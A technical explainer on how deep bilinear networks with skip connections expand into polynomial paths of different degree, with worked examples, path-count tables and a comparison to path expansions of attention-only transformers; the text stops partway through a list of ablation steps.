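# Expanding deep bilinear networks with skip connections into paths of different polynomial degree

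## What are bilinear layers and skip connections?

A bilinear layer is a neural-network layer that applies two linear maps to its input, multiplies the results entry by entry, and applies a third linear map to the products. A skip connection adds a layer's input, unchanged, to the layer's output. A network built only from these parts computes a polynomial in its input, and anyone with the weights can in principle expand that polynomial into separate terms, called paths. Standard networks do not allow this because their activation functions are not polynomials. Interest in the bilinear version comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations.

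### The layer and its interaction tensor

Write the input as a vector x with d entries. The layer has three weight matrices, L, R and D, and computes

D(Lx ⊙ Rx),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. L and R each turn x into r numbers, one per hidden unit, and D combines the r products into the outputs. The name comes from the version with two separate inputs, D(Lx ⊙ Ry), which is linear in x when y stays fixed and linear in y when x does. The layer uses the same x in both places, so its output is quadratic.

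A layer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show how this works. Let L send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 2x₂, x₁), let R send it to (x₁ − x₂, x₂), and let D add the first product to five times the second. The output is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + 5x₁x₂ = x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

For the input (2, 1) the hidden products are 4 and 2, which gives 4 + 10 = 14, and the polynomial gives 4 + 12 − 2 = 14 as well. The hidden units have dropped out of the right-hand side. What remains is one weight for each pair of inputs, with the factor that comes through L in the rows and the factor that comes through R in the columns:

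| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ | 2 | −2 |

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a table an interaction matrix. A layer with several outputs has one for each, and together they form a three-index array, the interaction tensor B:

Bᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ.

Output i of the layer is then the sum of Bᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k. B(x, x) denotes the vector of outputs.

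Storing B is rarely sensible. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, B has about 134 million entries, while the three matrices have about 3 million in total. But a layer built from the three matrices computes only r products, one for each hidden unit, so it is less expressive than a layer with a free choice of B, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.

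### Only the symmetric part counts

In the table, x₁ times x₂ has weight 4 and x₂ times x₁ has weight 2. These are the same product, so only the total weight of 6 affects the output, and weights of 3 and 3 would give the same result. Symmetrisation replaces both weights in each mirrored pair with their average, ½(Bᵢⱼₖ + Bᵢₖⱼ).

The discarded remainder is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its two input indices flips its sign. In the example, its rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For any antisymmetric matrix A, xᵀAx is a single number, so it equals its transpose xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. It must therefore be zero, so the remainder contributes nothing on any input.

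Conversely, if two layers give the same output for every input, their symmetrised tensors are identical, because the outputs determine those tensors. B(x + y, x + y) − B(x, x) − B(y, y) equals B(x, y) + B(y, x), which is twice the symmetrised tensor applied to x and y. Mathematicians call this polarisation, and it extends to polynomials of any degree. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, build on it to check from the weights alone whether two polynomial networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. Comparing the raw matrices would not work, because swapping L and R in the example swaps the 4 and the 2 without changing the function.

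A symmetric matrix also has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors v, so Pearce and colleagues can write a layer's output in any chosen direction as a sum of terms λ(v·x)², with no cross terms between eigenvectors. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 2.85 and −3.85, and for the input (2, 1) the two terms are about 14.16 and −0.16. The second term is small, even though its eigenvalue is larger in absolute size, because (2, 1) is nearly perpendicular to its eigenvector. A term's contribution therefore depends on the input as well as the eigenvalue.

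### Skip connections, the residual stream and degree

With a skip connection the layer becomes x + B(x, x), which requires as many outputs as inputs. In a stack, layer ℓ takes the vector xₗ and produces

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Bₗ(xₗ, xₗ).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding (the vector that represents an input token) and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its result back through another linear map. These additions are the only changes to the stream. Elhage and colleagues remark that this is unusual, because even ResNets, the image networks that made skip connections popular, apply activation functions to their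 stream. The difference is decisive for a polynomial network, since a sum of polynomials is a polynomial, but a ReLU anywhere on the stream would make the network no longer polynomial.

The degree of a term is the number of input variables it multiplies together, counting repeats, so x₁²x₂ has degree 3. The degree of a polynomial is the highest degree among its terms. A polynomial of degree n is homogeneous if all its terms have degree n or, equivalently, if scaling the input by c always scales the output by cⁿ. A bilinear layer without biases is homogeneous of degree 2, so doubling the example's input to (4, 2) quadruples the output from 14 to 56.

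A bilinear layer on its own gives the same output for an input and its negative, because (−1)² = 1. The output at (−2, −1) is again 14. With a skip connection, the results differ. Suppose the layer's output is added to the first coordinate and the second is left alone. The input (2, 1) then becomes (16, 1), and (−2, −1) becomes (12, −1). The function x + B(x, x) is no longer homogeneous, because it has a degree-1 part from the skip connection and a degree-2 part from the layer. A second layer multiplies mixtures of these parts, which produces paths of different degrees.

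### Biases as a constant input

Practical layers often have biases, constants b and c that the layer adds after each linear map. Multiplying out gives

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = Lx ⊙ Rx + (c ⊙ Lx + b ⊙ Rx) + b ⊙ c,

which Pearce and colleagues label the interaction, linear and constant terms. In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts the value that goes into the activation function. Here it also brings in terms of degree 1.

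A standard device removes the need to track these separately. Append a constant 1 to the input, so that x becomes (1, x), and put b and c into L and R as an extra first column. The layer again has the form D(Lx ⊙ Rx), and the interaction matrix gains one row and one column. Take the example with b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 0). The output gains the term x₁ − x₂, and the symmetrised table becomes:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
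|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| x₁ | ½ | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | −½ | 3 | −2 |

The top-left corner of the new table holds the constant term, the rest of the first row and column hold the linear terms, and the remaining block is the old table. The resulting polynomial is homogeneous of degree 2 in (1, x) but contains lower-degree terms in x. Degree here always means degree in x, so factors of 1 do not count.

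Dooms and colleagues observe that without the constant 1, a stack of L bilinear layers can express only terms of degree exactly 2ᴸ, which is a poor fit for real problems because they often depend on lower-degree terms. Their architecture, the χ-net, appends the 1 so that the stack can express terms of every degree up to 2ᴸ.

A skip connection also supplies lower-degree terms. A layer with a constant input can imitate a skip connection if L returns x and R returns all ones, since their product is then x. This uses d hidden units, and training has to find the weights, whereas a skip connection is built into the network.

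How much biases help seems to depend on the task. Pearce and colleagues left them out of most of their experiments because the models did no worse without them. The exception was a toy task of classifying whether an image was similar enough to a hidden target, where a learned threshold helped a great deal. They also report that models often don't learn to use the constants even when the layer has them.

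### Why interpretability researchers turned to them

The usual alternative is ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) is zero on half of the plane. A polynomial that is zero on half of the plane is zero everywhere, so no polynomial can reproduce this unit, and neither can a fixed table of pairwise weights. Whether a change in x₁ has any effect depends on x₂, and in a larger layer it depends on every other input. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes the resulting interactions between input features as "typically of all orders". One can still stack a gated layer's three weight matrices into a single array, but the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that this array does not act as an operator on the input in the way that B does.

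*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) contrasts ReLU and bilinear layers by their modifier, the vector that multiplies a linear function of the input elementwise. In a ReLU layer, the modifier of Wx is a pattern of 1s and 0s, which in general can only be found by computing Wx and checking the sign of each entry. Explaining the layer by this pattern is therefore circular, because finding the pattern requires the computation being explained. In a bilinear layer, the modifier of Rx is Lx, which is linear in the input, and each output is a sum over pairs of input features.

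*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces the bilinear layer through the gated linear units of Dauphin and colleagues (2016) to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. Sharkey's proposal to use the layer for interpretability addressed a gap in the earlier framework. Elhage and colleagues had expanded small transformers into sums of paths, but only transformers made up of attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. They reported much less success with the other main component, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which hold roughly two thirds of a typical model's parameters. Sharkey showed that a one-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs can be expanded in the same way, and left the deeper cases as "lengthy exercises for the reader".

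Pearce and colleagues found a circuit in a six-layer language model that illustrates what pairwise weights can reveal. One output feature becomes active after negations such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words. In the interaction matrix for that feature, input features for negation and input features for negative sentiment have strong positive weights with each other and negligible weights with themselves, so the layer works much like an AND gate. Two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example by hand. The features came from sparse autoencoders, a separate method that relies on data, but the weights between the features came from the model alone.

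### What the architecture costs

Two studies compared how well networks learn with bilinear layers and with gated layers, their closest alternative. Gated layers have the same two linear maps but apply an activation function to one of them. ReGLU uses ReLU, and SwiGLU uses a similar but smooth function called Swish. Shazeer trained transformers with matched parameters and computation to fill in missing stretches of text. Pearce and colleagues trained models of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared them both after equal amounts of data and after equal training time. Lower numbers are better in both studies, but the numbers are not comparable between studies.

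| Layer | Shazeer, log-perplexity | Pearce and colleagues, loss at equal data | Pearce and colleagues, loss at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | – | – |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 | 1.336 |

In Shazeer's test, the bilinear layer did better than plain ReLU and slightly worse than the best gated layers. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. The gap nearly disappeared at equal training time, though Pearce and colleagues warn that faster implementations could change this. On images, bilinear layers did slightly worse than ReLU. Dooms and colleagues trained χ-nets of one to four layers to recognise house numbers in photographs, and accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 86.5%, compared with 85.7% to 88.0% for ReLU networks of the same depths.

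A 2026 experiment that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite in favour of polynomial models also replaced standard attention with a bilinear version. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which is not a polynomial. The bilinear version multiplies two linear attention patterns instead. The experimenter trained four language models of about 500 million parameters and counted how many batches of text each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference to this number, and using bilinear attention as well raised it by about 4%.

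That figure is rough, partly because the models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. The comparison also treated the two kinds of attention as equally fast per step, although softmax attention ran much faster thanks to optimised code. The bilinear variant wasn't polynomial throughout, since it still normalised part of the attention computation. The experimenter estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The polynomial variants did much worse at a smaller size, around that of GPT-2 small. The experimenter attributed this to training settings that earlier users had tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size, so it is weak evidence that the variants improve with scale.

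The models in these comparisons are small by current standards, and developers of deployed language models still mostly choose gated layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* treats this as the main practical obstacle, arguing that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch, but it may be possible to convert an existing model instead. Pearce and colleagues started with TinyLlama, an already trained 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers, and gradually made its Swish function linear over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept Swish, and the gap was still shrinking.

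## What terms appear when the layers are multiplied out?

Multiplying out a stack of bilinear layers takes only school algebra, because a bilinear layer distributes over sums. Write x for the input and hₗ for the residual stream after ℓ layers, so that h₀ = x and

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Bₗ(hₗ₋₁, hₗ₋₁).

Assume for now that the layers have no biases. Given two different inputs, Bₗ(u, v) is linear in each of them, and therefore

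Bₗ(u + v, u + v) = Bₗ(u, u) + Bₗ(u, v) + Bₗ(v, u) + Bₗ(v, v).

### From one layer to two

After one layer the stream is h₁ = x + B₁(x, x). The second layer takes this whole sum as both of its inputs. Putting u = x and v = B₁(x, x) into the rule above gives

h₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), x) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)).

With a symmetrised B₂ the order of the inputs makes no difference, so the two mixed terms are equal:

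h₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)).

This is an exact identity. The degree of Bₗ(u, v) is the degree of u plus the degree of v, so the five terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

Two bilinear layers with skip connections produce terms of degrees 1, 2, 3 and 4. The degree-3 terms arise when one input of the second layer comes through the skip connection and the other comes through the first layer. The common shorthand that each layer doubles the degree omits these terms. For example, suppose a stream has four coordinates, with the input in the first three and zero in the fourth. Layer 1 multiplies coordinates 1 and 2 and adds the product to coordinate 4. Layer 2 then multiplies coordinates 3 and 4 and adds that product to coordinate 4, which becomes x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The cubic term requires layer 2 to receive both the original x₃ and the product x₁x₂.

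Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when layers cannot build on each other in this way. They trained transformers made of bilinear layers with skip connections and attention layers without softmax to predict the value of an unknown polynomial from examples in the prompt. The polynomial had four variables and ten terms, including x₁x₂x₃ and x₂x₃x₄. In one ten-layer model, later bilinear layers could use the products that earlier ones had computed. In a second model, Sun and colleagues fixed some weights at zero so that every bilinear layer could use only the original inputs, which limits the bilinear features to degree 2 or lower.

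The restricted model had a much higher test loss, although it improved with more examples because it could still learn the quadratic part. It also had fewer trainable weights, so the missing paths may not explain all of the difference in loss. But its bilinear layers could not have produced a cubic feature, regardless of training.

### The terms as trees

Each term can be drawn as a tree in which every copy of x is a leaf and every application of Bₗ is a branch point labeled ℓ, with two branches leading to its two inputs. Skip connections add nothing to the tree because they only let a branch bypass a layer. The table shows the trees for two layers. Its last column uses a network in which x is a single number, h₁ = x + 0.5x² and h₂ = h₁ + 0.2h₁².

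| Term | Tree | Degree | Value in the scalar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a single leaf | 1 | x |
| B₁(x, x) | branch point 1 with two leaves | 2 | 0.5x² |
| B₂(x, x) | branch point 2 with two leaves | 2 | 0.2x² |
| 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) | branch point 2 with a leaf on one side and, on the other, branch point 1 with two leaves | 3 | 0.2x³ |
| B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | branch point 2 with a copy of branch point 1 on each side, each with two leaves | 4 | 0.05x⁴ |

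The cubic coefficient is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the quartic one is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. Adding up the column gives

h₂ = x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³ + 0.05x⁴.

For x = 2, running the layers in order gives h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 4 + 3.2 = 7.2, and the polynomial gives 2 + 2.8 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 7.2. For x = −2, the polynomial's four terms are −2, 2.8, −1.6 and 0.8, which sum to zero. Running the layers also gives h₂ = 0, because h₁ is already zero.

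How much each degree contributes depends strongly on the size of the input. At x = 1, the linear term supplies 1 of 1.95, or about half. At x = 10, it supplies 10 of 780, while the quartic term supplies 500. Riggs (2026) notes in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* that scaling the input of a single bilinear layer by a factor a leaves each weight's share of the output unchanged. With skip connections, this holds only among terms of the same degree, because a term of degree d is multiplied by aᵈ.

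The same drawing rules work at any depth. The labels must decrease from the root to the leaves, because a layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Every binary tree that obeys this rule appears in the expansion. A binary tree with d leaves has d − 1 branch points, so a term of degree d contains d − 1 applications of B, however many layers the network has. Some of these applications can come from the same layer, as in the quartic term above, which applies B₁ twice and B₂ once.

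A path usually contains many monomials such as x₁x₂. With 512 inputs, each output of the single path B₁(x, x) can contain 131,328 different products of two inputs. The expansion splits the function according to the route the computation takes through the layers, and each route has a whole tensor of weights.

### How many trees there are

A recursion gives the number of trees of each degree. Let pₗ(t) be a polynomial in which the coefficient of tᵈ is the number of ordered trees of degree d after ℓ layers. "Ordered" means that swapping the two sides of a branch point gives a different tree, unless the sides are identical. A new layer keeps every existing tree, through the skip connection, and adds one new tree for each ordered pair of existing ones. Multiplying polynomials adds exponents, just as joining two trees adds degrees, so

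pₗ₊₁(t) = pₗ(t) + pₗ(t)², with p₀(t) = t.

The first steps are p₁ = t + t² and p₂ = t + 2t² + 2t³ + t⁴, which is the six-term expansion from before symmetrisation. Three layers give

p₃ = t + 3t² + 6t³ + 9t⁴ + 10t⁵ + 8t⁶ + 4t⁷ + t⁸.

Setting t = 1 gives the total number of trees. If there are n trees at one depth, there are n + n² at the next, so the totals for one to five layers are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists this sequence. A 2002 comment there by Emeric Deutsch describes the same trees in a slightly different form, in which every node has one or two branches and all leaves are at the same level. A node with one branch corresponds to a layer that the path skips.

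The 2ᴸ path count familiar from residual networks holds when all L layers are linear, because each path either goes through a layer or bypasses it. A bilinear layer has two inputs, and each can separately come through the layer below or bypass it, so a path splits in two at every bilinear layer it goes through. With skip connections, five linear layers have 32 paths, while five bilinear layers have more than three million.

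Removing a layer also eliminates a much larger share of the paths in a bilinear network than in a linear one. Deleting one of five linear layers leaves half of the paths intact. Deleting any one of five bilinear layers leaves a four-layer network with 1,806 trees, or one in every 1,807 of the original trees. At least by count, almost every path in a deep bilinear network therefore uses almost every layer. The paths in the five-layer network all come from the same five tensors, so training can't adjust them one at a time.

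The obvious objection to explaining a network through its expansion is that the expansion has too many terms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran unpublished experiments in 2022 that appear to have split ordinary networks into terms of different order. Riggs thinks the same approach would fail on bilinear transformers because the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially.

The number of trees grows much more slowly with depth at low degree, though. The degree-2 part of a network with L layers is B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + … + B_L(x, x), which has only L trees. The degree-3 part is the sum of 2Bⱼ(x, Bᵢ(x, x)) over all pairs of layers with i before j, which comes to L(L − 1) ordered trees. For any fixed degree d, the number grows polynomially with depth, approaching Lᵈ⁻¹ as the network gets deeper. A network of 100 layers has 975,150 ordered trees of degree 4, close to 100³, while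 its total across all degrees is a number with more than 10²⁹ digits.

### Merging mirror images

Counting ordered trees overstates the number of distinct terms, because mirrored trees can always share their combined contribution. In the four-coordinate example, suppose L in layer 2 picks out coordinate 3 and R picks out coordinate 4. Then B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) equals x₁x₂x₃ in the fourth coordinate, and its mirror image, B₂(B₁(x, x), x), equals zero. Exchanging L and R moves the whole cubic term to the other tree without changing the network's output. Symmetrising B₂ splits the term equally between the two trees.

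Sharkey's expansion of a one-layer transformer contains the same kind of pair, with attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in place of the first bilinear layer. In one sum, each head's output enters the bilinear layer's left matrix and the original embedding enters the right one, and a separate sum has the two swapped. The bilinear layer's other terms have the embedding on both sides or head outputs on both sides.

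After symmetrisation, the two ordered trees obtained by swapping different subtrees at a branch point are equal, so merging them contributes a factor of 2. The term B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁(x, x))) has two such branch points, so its coefficient in the expansion is 4. If there are m merged trees at one depth, there are m + m(m + 1)/2 at the next, because unordered pairs are counted instead of ordered ones.

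| Layers | Highest degree | Ordered trees | Merged trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,806 | 230 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,263,442 | 26,795 |

For three layers, the merged trees divide among the degrees as follows.

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered trees | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Merged trees | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

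Merging removes only some of the redundancy. In B₂(a, B₁(b, c)), with three separate inputs, symmetrising the layers makes b and c interchangeable, but not a and b, even though all three are copies of x in the actual network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work out which reorderings layer-by-layer symmetrisation covers. For the degree-4 tree of a two-layer network, it covers 8 of the 24 possible orders of the leaves, and for the degree-8 tree of a three-layer network, 128 of 40,320. Averaging over all orders would remove the remaining redundancy, but it would require building the full tensor and would destroy the tree structure that lets deep networks be stored in little memory. They therefore symmetrise only within each layer.

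Different trees of the same degree can also overlap in what they compute. In the scalar network, B₁ contributes 0.5x² and B₂ contributes 0.2x², for a total of 0.7x². Exchanging the two layers gives x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³ + 0.02x⁴, which matches the original up to degree 3 even though every quadratic path has changed. Inputs and outputs are therefore enough to measure the total degree-2 part, but dividing it among paths requires knowing the architecture and weights.

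### Why ordinary residual blocks do not give a finite sum

Skip connections invite a similar expansion in networks with other kinds of layers. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive one for a stack of n blocks of the form z + λF(z), where λ is a scale factor. It begins

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …,

where the second sum runs over pairs with i before j, and F′ⱼ(z) is the derivative of Fⱼ, its best linear approximation near z. The approximation is necessary because Fⱼ does not distribute over sums. Each step uses a Taylor series, which in general never ends, and the later terms involve ever higher derivatives. Dherin and Munn describe these as much harder to interpret.

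The Taylor series of a bilinear layer ends at second order. With B symmetrised, B(z + v, z + v) equals B(z, z) + 2B(z, v) + B(v, v), where the middle term is the derivative applied to v and the last is the entire remainder. F′₂(x)F₁(x) then becomes 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)), the degree-3 term of the two-layer network. Each application of B contributes one factor of λ, and a term of degree d contains d − 1 applications, so it has a factor of λᵈ⁻¹ and sorting the terms by powers of λ also sorts them by degree.

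Dherin and Munn argue that very deep residual networks become unstable without normalisation, the rescaling of activations that most networks use, because of the number of terms. They count at least 2ⁿ terms and propose λ = 1/n to keep the total from growing too large. The bilinear counts fit this proposal well, since there are roughly Lᵈ⁻¹ trees of degree d and each would shrink by a factor of Lᵈ⁻¹. But the argument holds only if the terms are similar in size and mostly add up, and the scalar network at x = −2 shows that they can also cancel. In their experiments, networks with the larger value λ = 1/√n still trained stably and were more accurate than those with 1/n, so stability does not seem to require offsetting the growth completely.

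### Stacks without skip connections

Without skip connections, a bilinear network expands into a single tree. Two layers compute B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)), and L layers compute one term of degree 2ᴸ in which every branch passes through every layer. The scalar network would reduce to 0.05x⁴. A two-layer network of this kind could not produce x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, and a five-layer network could produce only products of 32 inputs.

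The figure 2ᴸ also appears in earlier work on polynomial networks. In *Π-nets*, Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) designed image networks whose output is a polynomial in the input, and pointed out that stacking N polynomials of degree 2 gives a polynomial of degree 2ᴺ. Which lower degrees are also present depends on which terms below degree 2 each polynomial contains.

One of their designs uses skip connections but grows far more slowly. Each layer multiplies the running result by a linear map of the original input z and then adds the running result back:

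xₙ = (Uₙᵀz) ⊙ xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₁, with x₁ = U₁ᵀz.

Unrolled across its layers, this network computes U₁ᵀz ⊙ (1 + U₂ᵀz) ⊙ … ⊙ (1 + U_Nᵀz). Each layer after the first either multiplies a term by a linear function of the raw input or passes it on unchanged. For N = 5 this gives 16 terms, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of degrees 1 to 5. A bilinear residual network of the same depth reaches degree 32 and expands into millions of trees, only because it feeds the running result into both sides of each product.

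Another design by Chrysos and colleagues has no skip connections and still produces every degree from 1 to N. It adds a learned constant vector to the running result before multiplying by the input, so a layer can multiply the input by a constant instead of by an earlier product.

### A constant input can replace the skip connection

The χ-net also relies on a constant, an appended 1. Dooms and colleagues justify it by citing earlier work on the low-degree structure of real problems. Their ablations vary only the depth, so they did not measure how much the constant helps, but their trained three-layer model used it heavily.

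A χ-net of L layers can be written as a full binary tree with 2ᴸ leaves, each holding (1, x). Each term in the expansion comes from choosing either the 1 or the x at every leaf, and its degree is the number of x's chosen. Two layers have four leaves and so 16 terms: one of degree 0, four of degree 1, six of degree 2, four of degree 3 and one of degree 4. Symmetrising layer by layer merges many of these terms, as before.

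A skip connection fits into the same arrangement, through the d extra hidden units that each multiply one entry of the stream h by 1. If L′, R′ and D′ are the layer's matrices with these units appended,

D′(L′(1, h) ⊙ R′(1, h)) = D(Lh ⊙ Rh) + h ⊙ 1 = B(h, h) + h,

where the last 1 stands for a vector of ones. One more unit computes 1 × 1 and passes the constant to the next layer. A layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and a skip connection thus equals a layer with 2,561 hidden units and no skip connection. In the scalar network, the first layer becomes the interaction matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0.5), which gives x + 0.5x² when applied to (1, x).

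After this conversion, every path of the residual network fits into the full binary tree. In a two-layer network, B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) has leaves 1, x, x and x, and the direct path has one x and three 1s. Any method for plain stacks of bilinear layers therefore also applies to residual ones, though the conversion requires the extra units.

The two architectures still differ in what training can change. In a residual network without biases, the degree-1 part is always x, and an input of zero gives an output of zero. If a matrix E maps the data into the stream and a matrix U maps the stream to the outputs, the direct path is UE, and the bilinear layers cannot change it. With a constant input, every layer can add its own linear and constant terms, so the network can learn its linear part across all its layers.

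Biases in a residual network have the same effect, and they add many paths. One layer with biases produces five terms, x and the four products from multiplying out the two biased linear maps. In general, a layer that receives n terms produces n + (n + 1)² terms, because the skip connection passes on the n terms and each side of the product has n + 1 choices, the n terms and the bias. The totals for one, two and three layers are 5, 41 and 1,805, each one less than the total for a network without biases that has one more layer.

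## How does this compare with paths in attention-only transformers?

Elhage and colleagues' expansion of attention-only transformers, which Sharkey later extended, also uses skip connections to turn a product of layers into a sum of paths. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure in earlier work on what attention networks can express. The paths in an attention-only transformer are simpler than those in a bilinear network because they don't branch when the attention patterns are fixed.

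### From attention layers to a sum of paths

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a separate residual stream for each one. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' residual stream vectors. Each head in an attention layer moves information between tokens according to an attention pattern A, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. The head also multiplies each vector it moves by the same matrix M, so its output is AXM. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to X.

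A layer is therefore the identity plus a sum of heads. If the first layer has patterns Aᵢ and matrices Mᵢ, and the second has patterns Cⱼ and matrices Nⱼ, the two layers together give

X + Σᵢ AᵢXMᵢ + Σⱼ CⱼXNⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ CⱼAᵢXMᵢNⱼ.

The first term is the direct path, which can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The two single sums contain the paths through one head, and the double sum contains the paths through a first-layer head followed by a second-layer head. Along each two-head path, the two patterns multiply into one pattern and the two matrices into one matrix, so the pair behaves like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. With H heads in each layer, there are 1 + 2H + H² = (1 + H)² terms. For H = 12, there are 169: the direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads.

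For a small example, let each token's vector be a single number, and let each layer have one head that always attends to the previous token. The first head multiplies what it moves by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. After the first layer, the third token's stream is x₃ + 0.5x₂ and the second token's is x₂ + 0.5x₁. The second layer adds 0.2 times the latter to the former:

x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₁.

The last term comes from the virtual head, which reaches two tokens back although neither real head does. The weights 0.5 and 0.2 are the same as in the scalar bilinear network, but the layers here add inputs and never multiply them together, so every term has degree 1.

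Elhage and colleagues could read some behaviour directly from the single-head terms. Multiplying a head's matrix by the embedding and output matrices gives a table of how strongly each attended token raises or lowers the probability of each next token. In a one-layer model, the eigenvalues of these tables suggested that 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied the tokens they attended to. The researchers could also explain one kind of error from the weights. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the head's pattern determines how much "in" or "at" attends to "keep", its matrix determines how attending to "keep" changes the prediction, and neither can take all three words into account.

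### Query-key circuits

The expansion treats the patterns as constants, but a real head computes its pattern from X. It gives every pair of tokens a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 for each attending token. Elhage and colleagues justify holding the patterns fixed by imagining that the model runs twice on the same text, recording the patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second. Ignoring normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the path terms add up to exactly what the model computed. A different text produces different patterns, and so a different linear function.

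They analyse the scores separately, as query-key circuits. The score between an attending token i and a source token j is S(xᵢ, xⱼ), a function that is linear in each of its two inputs. In the first layer both inputs are embeddings. In the second layer both are sums, containing an embedding and the outputs of H heads, and multiplying out the score gives (1 + H)² terms:

- one term with the original embedding on both sides;
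- H terms with a head's output on the attending side, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition;
- H terms with a head's output on the source side, called K-composition;
- H² terms with head outputs on both sides.

In a model with 12 heads per layer, each second-layer head thus has its own 169 score terms, in addition to the model's 169 paths to the output. In the remaining case, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition, a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has written. This creates virtual heads.

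The main mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in their small two-layer models depends on K-composition. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, builds a toy version by hand for a text in which "the quick brown fox" appears once and "the quick brown" appears again later. A first-layer head writes the previous token's identity into each token's stream, so the stream at "fox" records that "brown" came before it. At the second "brown", a second-layer head uses that record to attend to "fox" and copies it as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues named such heads induction heads and showed that they also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The expansion with fixed patterns includes the copying step but not how the head selects the right token, because it takes the attention patterns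 as given.

### Removing paths by the number of heads

Elhage and colleagues tested which heads compose by multiplying the matrices of each first-layer head with those of each second-layer head. They compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors and with what random matrices would give. In one two-layer model, the only significant composition they reported was K-composition with a single first-layer head. Part of this result later turned out to come from a bug in their software. The corrected calculation showed more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

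Small scores for individual pairs also leave open whether the virtual heads matter in aggregate. Elhage and colleagues therefore ablated whole groups of terms, sorted by order, meaning the number of heads on the path. A virtual head's contribution doesn't exist as a separate activation that one could set to zero. They got around this by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
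2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path remains, and the loss measures how well it predicts.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. This restores the single-head terms.
4. Repeat the third step to restore paths through two heads, then three, and so on.

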